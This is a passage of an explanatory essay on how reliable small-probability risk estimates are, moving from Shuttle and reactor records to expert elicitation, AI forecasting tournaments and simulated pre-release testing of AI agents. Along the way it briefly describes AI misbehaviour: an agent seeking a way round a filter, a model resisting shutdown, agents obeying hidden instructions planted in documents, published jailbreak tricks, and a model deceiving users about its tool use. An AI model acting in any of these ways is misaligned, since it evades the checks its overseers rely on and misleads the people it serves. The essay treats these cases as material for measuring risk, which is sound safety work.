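For the first flight, 1 in 12 is the better figure because it comes from Hamlin's study itself. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the study's estimates, which then rise to 1 in 10. *Florida Today* gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, dates that article to 13 February, seven months before Hamlin presented the paper at a conference.

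On these estimates, NASA was lucky to complete 24 flights before it lost a shuttle. The chance of that was about 8% if the risk per flight was 1 in 10, and 12% if it was 1 in 12. The simplest statistical method would have misled the managers less than their own judgement did. After 24 flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the risk was still about 12% per flight, or 1 in 9, which is above both retrospective estimates.

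However, the retrospective figures also come from a model, and they depend on how well engineers understood the seals and the debris after the accidents. One loss in the first 25 flights is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 20%, so flight history can't confirm that the risk was 1 in 12 rather than, say, 1 in 40.

### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of the mid-1970s was the first modern probabilistic risk assessment. It predicted one core-melt accident per 20,000 years of operation for American commercial reactors. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The observed rate is about one per 5,000 years, four times the prediction.

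Three accidents don't determine a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 24,000 reactor-years to one in 1,700, and the prediction lies just inside it. If the prediction had been exactly right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. This is some evidence that the study was too optimistic, but much weaker evidence than the factor of four suggests. Even if there had been no accidents in those 15,080 years, that would only have shown that the rate was below about one in 5,000, which is not enough to confirm the prediction.

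The result also depends on what counts as one accident. In a longer version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues attribute three core melts to Fukushima but count them as one because a single event started them. Counting each melt would give five in 15,080 years, or about one every 3,000 years. But the five would not be independent, so the usual confidence interval would be too narrow. The study's prediction was also for American reactors, while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere, and Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design.

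Benjamin and colleagues also calculate a rate for the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. That rate is one in 2,000, ten times the prediction. They conclude that the true risk at the time of the study was four to ten times the study's estimate. The upper figure is less reliable because it is based on two accidents and on a period that ends soon after the second, which tends to make the rate high.

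### Unknown and underappreciated risks

The causes of the reactor accidents are more informative about the method than their number. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had left out of the relevant calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took the kind of harmful actions that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. Counting it alone gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted one in 20,000. The rest of the gap between the predicted and observed rates comes from accident paths that the study had omitted.

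They call such paths unknown and underappreciated risks, meaning that a risk model either omits them or rates them too low. Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers already knew that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the vehicle. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists 14 flights before Challenger on which gas got past or damaged the seals, or on which similar sealing problems occurred. Poorly tested models and overconfidence after earlier successes led NASA to rate these risks too low.

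To measure the effect, Benjamin and colleagues took the retrospective model of the Shuttle, removed what the two accidents had revealed, and compared the two versions. Just before the Challenger flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have calculated at the time. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was still about three.

They found a similar pattern in rockets that failed often enough to count. Fifteen families of rockets failed on 21 of their first 75 launches, taking the first five of each, or 28%. Over all launches, the average failure rate was about 7%. For three early families they also estimated how much of the initial risk came from unknown and underappreciated causes:

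| Rocket | Background | Total initial risk ÷ known initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz | new, built under extreme time pressure | about 10 |
| Atlas | new, built under fairly strong time pressure | about 3 |
| Delta | developed from the earlier Thor rocket | about 1 |

No risk assessments exist for the earliest of these rockets, so the known part of their risk is estimated from later failure rates. The order of the ratios is therefore more reliable than their exact values. Delta's designers had already replaced the parts that proved unreliable in Thor, which failed on five of its ten launches in its first year.

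Across these rockets and the Shuttle, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, because engineers corrected each hidden problem once it appeared. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps. It hardly changed over the first 25 flights, fell after each accident, and by the end was almost ten times lower than at the start. It also rose once, by about 80%, when more debris began to hit the vehicle after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the tank, as environmental rules required.

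Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, give a different reason for the optimism. They reviewed more than 50 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and concluded that most had human root causes, such as inadequate testing, while risk models concentrated on faulty hardware. One rocket lost control in 1999 because somebody had typed the wrong exponent into its software and several checks failed to catch it. In their alternative method, experts score a programme on a dozen kinds of human error. For one rocket, this gave a failure probability of 4.46%, compared with an actual rate of 6.67%. The actual rate is equivalent to one failure in 15 flights, which would be compatible with a true failure probability anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, so the agreement is little evidence for the method.

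Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin for the missing risks, as project managers hold money in reserve. They expect the share of risk that is missed to be larger when a system is complex, uses new technology or exceeds its designers' experience, and when the organisation is short of time or puts other goals ahead of safety. Several of these conditions apply to AI companies.

But the company couldn't just multiply its 3 in a billion by five or ten. Those ratios come from systems whose modelled risks were far higher, such as roughly 1 in 50 per flight for the Shuttle before Challenger. An overlooked path with a probability of one in a million would have made no visible difference to those risks, but it would raise the total for the company's agent more than 300-fold. As with the valves, the more safeguards analysts multiply together, the larger the factor by which one omitted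 cause can make their estimate wrong.

### Adapting the method to AI

In 2025, several groups tried to apply this kind of analysis to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the engineers' version doesn't transfer directly. Analysts can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. For example, an agent, unlike a valve, may look for a way round a filter in order to finish a task.

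Their framework therefore starts with lists of the AI system's capabilities and knowledge, and of what it can access. Assessors use these lists to look for possible harms, then trace step by step the paths by which each harm could spread from the system into society. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each path and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

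Assessors give each estimate as a range, typically spanning a factor of ten, because the evidence doesn't support exact numbers. The uncertainty grows quickly when they multiply these estimates. If each of the company's three numbers had a range that wide, the product would span a factor of 1,000. A range from 3 in a billion to 3 in a million means between 0.03 and 30 expected failures in ten million tasks. The company would almost certainly see no failures at the low end of that range and at least one at the high end.

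*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, found that most published estimates measure only a model's capabilities. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could help an attacker, but not how many attackers would use it, whom they would target, or how much damage would follow. The paper treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which should produce a likelihood and an amount of harm.

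They also criticise published work for neglecting the dependence between steps. One tool they recommend is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. For the company's agent, the assessor would estimate how often the filter fails when the monitor has already missed the attempt. With the shared list, this is about 9%, compared with 0.1% for the filter on its own. A network helps only if the assessor has thought of the dependence and can estimate its size.

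Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. For AI, the researchers call for research into systems that developers can prove safe, because nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe.

Both approaches require somebody to think of the accident in advance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this requirement as the central problem. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate from past events gives the last two groups no weight.

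Carpenter and colleagues build on a practice in American terrorism insurance. The government gives insurers a detailed story, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write equally detailed stories about AI. Insurance underwriters, working separately from the writers, would then judge how likely each event is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the answers, and the process would repeat so that the stories cover more events that nobody had previously imagined.

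In the simplest version of their model, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters expected an event once in 200 years, with an average loss of $10 billion, it would add $50 million a year to the total expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about its costs, the process gives better estimates than past events alone. They add that writing out a scenario in detail can also reduce exaggerated fears, when it turns out to require many unlikely steps.

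That comparison sets a low standard, since the record of past catastrophic AI failures is nearly empty. The process also relies on the underwriters' numbers being reasonably accurate. Insurers can normally correct their prices as claims come in, but there are no claims for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. We also can't tell from the number of scenarios already written how many are missing.

### Which inputs come from measurement?

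For the company's agent, testers can measure several of the numbers in the tree, though not all of them.

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| How often the agent attempts an unauthorised login | measured, as an upper bound from clean tests |
| How often each safeguard fails on its own | measured with staged attempts |
| How often both safeguards fail together | measured if testers stage joint attempts, otherwise judged |
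| How much harm a login does | mostly judged |
| How much risk comes from paths outside the tree | judged |

The numbers based on judgement can change the result far more than the measured ones, even though the measured ones make it look well founded. The shared list changed the answer 90-fold without changing any of the separately measured failure rates.

Older risk assessments also contain judgement. Boyer lists expert opinion among NASA's sources for failure rates, and says that the probability of one event given another, such as the Shuttle crashing if a tyre bursts on landing, usually comes from expert opinion or direct experience. Engineers can tolerate some error in these conditional probabilities. Boyer says they typically lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so a mistake within that range changes the result by at most a factor of nine. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explain in *2009 Space Shuttle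 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that NASA also used the Shuttle assessment to identify the largest contributors to risk and help managers reduce them. Such a ranking can be correct even when errors make the total probability badly wrong.

For a general loss of control, most of the probabilities in the tree have to come from judgement, including how often a model that resists shutdown would succeed outside the laboratory and how often people would then fail to regain control. Two careful assessors could differ by a factor of 100 on each of these two steps, and so by a factor of 10,000 on the whole path.

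## How far can experts be trusted on small probabilities?

In the early 1980s, NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the Shuttle's risk that differed by a factor of 1,000. The organisers of a formal elicitation would try to find out why two such groups disagree. Some would also test both groups on questions with known answers before relying on either.

### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert first gives an estimate alone. The organisers then show everyone the group's answers without names, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. The experts then revise their estimates.

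Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used a variant called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Between their first and second estimates, the experts talk to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they aren't asked to agree. The organisers then combine the final estimates mathematically. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which follows the same protocol, each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval, because this format helps to reduce overconfidence.

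Experts can give very different probabilities because they interpret the question differently. For example, one assessor of the company's agent might count a login with a password that a user left in a file as unauthorised, while another might not. Murray and colleagues had to discard the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. But if experts still disagree after they have understood the question and seen the same evidence, a Delphi study doesn't show who is more likely to be right.

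### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before pooling their answers. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known pooling method that evaluates experts' performance. The experts answer questions from their own field that they don't know the answers to, but that the organisers can check now or soon. One such question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

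For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle one, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score measures how far the actual shares *s* depart from these expected shares *p*. For *N* questions, the organisers calculate

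*D* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. It is near 1 for a very good match and near 0 for a very poor one.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the organisers also calculate an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The organisers choose the cutoff that gives the pooled answer the best combined score.

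Here is an example with three experts and ten test questions. The information scores are invented, and the calibration scores are calculated as if each expert's errors fell as evenly as possible on both sides.

| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 | 77% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 23% |
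| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.005 | none |

Expert C gives the most precise answers and is wrong most often. In a panel with equal weights, C would have as much influence as A.

### Do the weights improve the answer?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 5%. If all had been well calibrated, only about one in 20 would have scored that low.

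The quantities of interest seldom become known, so Cooke and colleagues checked the weights on the test questions. They set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the pooled answers on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 studies would be about two in ten million.

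The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was slightly lower than that of equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54). For single best estimates, much of the improvement came from combining the experts' full distributions instead of just averaging their middle values, as people often do. Averaging the middle values produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those of a pool that combined the full distributions with equal weights. For the question about ground beef, the average of the middle values was 533, while the middle value of either pool was close to 200.

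Earlier tests gave less support to performance weights. In a review of these tests, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that Robert Clemen found performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended their analysis to 40. These researchers removed one question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this biases the test against performance weights, because an expert who did badly on the removed question gains weight just when the pool is used to predict it. Their own analysis of 33 studies, which are among the 49, favoured performance weights in 26. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both favourable papers, although he has published the data for others to check.

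Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the members were equally good, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled panels' scores in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the experts might be interchangeable in about a fifth of the panels.

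This is good evidence for testing experts on quantities like the number of contaminated samples. But each panel had about 12 test questions on average, and those questions checked probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%.

### Calibration at one in 10,000

An expert whose 5% estimates are accurate may still be wrong by a factor of 100 about one-in-10,000 events. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduces separate checks for extreme outcomes, which can show whether a forecaster overestimates or underestimates their probability. Its example uses weather forecasts, for which there are long records.

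Few other forecasters have enough data to test their small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to each of many independent events. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 resolved forecasts without a single event, or eight years at ten forecasts a day, to show with 95% confidence that the true frequency is no higher. The same record would be needed to show that the estimate is too high, and even if the true frequency were one in 100,000, there would be only a 74% chance of obtaining it. Serious underestimates show up sooner. If the true frequency were one in 1,000, about 6,300 forecasts would have a 95% chance of exposing the error.

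In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability, and G does the same except that it never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

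These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and luck in which events happen has a much larger effect on their scores than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of this luck would cancel out. On the same assumptions, the logarithmic rule would then need about 110,000 questions, of which only about 1,100 would concern events with a probability below 1%, where the two forecasters differ. But if G's lower limit were one in 10,000, it would take about 110,000 questions about events even rarer than that, far more than any tournament has included.

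According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid numbers close to 0 or 1, and the tendency to avoid extremes can persist when researchers pool the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but being asked to think about it leads them to make it far too large.

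### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the Institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

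Rose Hadshar and the Institute published the forecasts about AI. Extinction meant that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
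| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight for extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. Members of each group also disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

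Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% in the top fifth of experts, which had only five members. There is little evidence that people who predict other forecasters well also predict the distant future well, so these lower figures may not be more reliable. The superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

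The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how the groups did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved. Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
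|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, so together they are little stronger as evidence than any one alone, which would favour the experts' forecasts by between two to one and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour those forecasts by about 65 to one.

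Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have been right about AI partly because they expect technology to advance quickly. Individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

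The Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the resolved questions don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk. They are evidence against the superforecasters' expectations about the speed of progress, but correcting those expectations would not remove the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1% if human-level AI arrives by 2070, up from 0.225% without that condition. Experts gave 6%, up from 2%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after such AI arrives, which none of the resolved questions tested.

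### Estimates of misuse

More recent panels have considered how much AI would help people who want to cause harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

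Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. Later tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Experts also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. They put it at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

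In another study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had mid-2025 language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

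| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. There were only 17 virologists, however, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The two studies suggest that forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on tests and overestimated how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

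When the forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial, their median estimate of the annual risk of a major outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the trial, the middle half of their estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. They had been badly wrong about the trial, but nobody can check their estimates of the outbreak risk, so it is hard to say whether they should have changed them more.

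For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to ask experts about things closer to what they know. Their pilot study covered a single step of an attack, whether a criminal group already inside a large company's systems can create working malware. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without AI. For each of five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, the experts then estimated the chance if that exercise were the hardest the group's AI model could solve. They gave 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve all the exercises.

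These probabilities are not small, which is an advantage of dividing an accident into steps. People can learn from experience whether events they consider 30% likely happen 30% of the time. But the pilot is weak evidence about the step itself, because only seven experts answered every question, each exercise lasted 15 minutes, and opinions differed widely.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the models. They disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attacks and the amount of damage than about the probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

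For the other risk models, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. These agreed closely with the human experts on probabilities, but often gave lower figures for the quantities and were more certain. Simulated experts from one language model probably share its errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

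### How pooling changes the answer

An organiser who has to report one number can choose among several ways to combine the estimates. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of at least one unauthorised login by the company's agent at 0.1%, and another puts it at 25%. Their arithmetic mean is 12.6%. The organiser could also convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean:

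√(0.001/0.999 × 0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.018

which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. If the company had decided to accept a risk of up to 5%, the choice of average would determine whether it released the agent.

| Method | One assessor at 0.1%, one at 25% | Nine assessors at 0.1%, one at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Median | 12.6% | 0.1% |

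The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. It is correct if one of the two assessors understands the agent, the other doesn't, and the company can't tell which. The chance of a login is then half of 0.1% plus half of 25%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both assessors have the same understanding of the agent and their estimates differ because of random errors in judging the order of magnitude.

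The two averages also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the company learns something that multiplies each assessor's odds by ten, so that their estimates rise to about 1% and 77%. The geometric method then gives 15%, whether the company updates the estimates before or after pooling them. The arithmetic mean gives 39% if the company updates before pooling and 59% if it updates afterwards. The 59% figure is right if only one assessor understands the agent, because the evidence also makes the more worried assessor more credible.

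Experiments don't settle which average is better for rare events. Colson and Cooke report on a related method that averages the ends of experts' ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another that it lies between 10 and 11, this method gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Its calibration score was below 5% in 18 of 33 studies, which is a reason to average whole distributions arithmetically when estimating quantities. For probabilities of rare events, however, an arithmetic mean will be too high if the experts' estimates tend to be too high.

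The tournament's organisers reported medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect. But if the few people who give high estimates know something the others don't, the median won't reflect what they know.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or with a reliable model of how the event would come about. Scientists have both for asteroid impacts, since they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate the damage from a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of extinction risk from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they think forecasters have neither suitable past cases nor such a model.

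They also think that the estimates are probably too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, but only a small penalty for overestimating the probability of a rare event, so an unsure forecaster may prefer the upper end of a range. This last reason is weaker than it seems, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider plausible, weighted by how likely they think each is. For a single event, that mean is the correct probability to report, even when it is far above the most likely value.

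Their main objection is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a guess doesn't provide any. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions, so the argument doesn't rule out the company asking its assessors about the agent.

One reply is that society already acts on subjective probabilities of events that can't repeat. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet gives the example of a company's possible bankruptcy. No formal method produces its probability, but investors' guesses affect the share price, which other people use to make decisions. A reader objected that investors lose money when they guess badly, while people who forecast extinction don't. Thousands of other bankruptcies also help correct share prices. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports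 the more general reply that every event is unique in some way, and shows that forecasters can become more accurate about unique political events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics but say they object to AI forecasts because evidence is lacking.

A stronger reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose the company would earn $10 million by releasing its agent and lose $1 billion if the agent broke into another firm's server. The release is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a break-in is below

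$10 million ÷ $1 billion = 1%

A manager who approves it is acting as if the risk were lower than that. If the manager refuses to give a number, colleagues can't challenge it or compare it with the evidence. Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing their uncertain estimates of cyber risk, because specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the danger. One of their readers replied that the risk could also be high, and that policies should work in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is a defensible principle about liberty, but it doesn't show that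 the risk is low, and a government that follows it still accepts whatever risk there is.

Their criticism counts against treating 0.38% or 3% as a measurement, but less against using a range to see whether a decision depends on the disagreement. In *Rejoinder* (2006), Bedford, Quigley and Walls, who study expert judgement in engineering, thought that probability intervals might help to set bounds on undesirable events. In the company's case, the two assessors' estimates of 0.1% and 25% lie on opposite sides of the 1% threshold. Both ways of averaging them give more than 1%, which is a reason against the release, but the company would learn more by finding out what the assessors disagree about and testing that.

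## What if the system changes, or behaves differently when tested?

A failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the tasks, the agent and its behaviour all stay the same. Any of these can change with an AI agent, and the measured rate may then be too high or too low.

Suppose half of a test set consists of documents with hidden instructions, and an agent obeys one in 1,000 of them. In real use, only one task in 1,000 includes such a document. Another one in 1,000 involves a payment service that opened after the tests, and the agent misuses it once in 100 times. The testers measure a failure rate of 5 in 10,000, but the real rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. Their figure is about 45 times too high, yet their tests missed the source of about nine-tenths of the real failures. They can correct for the excess of hidden instructions by counting how often these turn up in real use, but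 they can discover the payment failures only from real use.

### Tests built from real use

Developers can reduce both errors by taking their tests from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut conversations off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model judged whether the reply showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the newer model's release, the researchers ran the same judge on its real conversations to check the forecast.

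Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that allowed a comparison, they got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for tests made of prompts that had caused trouble before. Tests that concentrate on difficult cases can be useful for finding failures but poor at predicting how common they will be.

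But for GPT-5.4, simulation did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. This was the only model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for only three of these. It was closer for eight of the 11 that changed more. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so the method still has some value, although 11 cases is a small sample.

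The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2. To find the cause, they repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations, and most of the largest errors remained. These errors came more from differences between the simulated and real environments than from what users were asking. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

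Simulations based on real traffic are still limited by sample size. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, they set their detection threshold at about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the company's agent would fail about 300 times in ten million tasks.

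Agents are also harder to simulate than conversations, because they change the systems they act on. Testers who let an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents in which any tool that could change something returned an invented reply. The tests caught faulty tool calls quickly but left side effects untested, and the failure in the case of the company's agent is a side effect.

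Williams and colleagues tried to make such invented replies more realistic, using about 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside OpenAI. A language model simulated the tools' replies, with access to the original record, a copy of the code, past replies from similar tools and a read-only connection to network services. A second model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original record helps less when the new agent acts differently from the old one, which is also when the new agent is most likely to do something nobody has seen before.

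Outsiders don't have a company's private records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is a modest loss of accuracy for conversations, but nobody has shown that public records would work as well for agents.

### Users and models that change

An agent's failure rate can change even if the agent doesn't, because users learn what it will do. Suppose one task in ten million contains a trick that gets the agent to break a rule half the time. The trick adds 5 in 100 million to the failure rate. If somebody publishes the trick and its use rises to one task in 10,000, it adds 5 in 100,000, a thousand times as much, and an estimate made before publication is far too low. An estimate can also become too high, since users stop giving an agent work it does badly.

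The company can measure this only by continuing to count after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users weren't the only cause of the variation.

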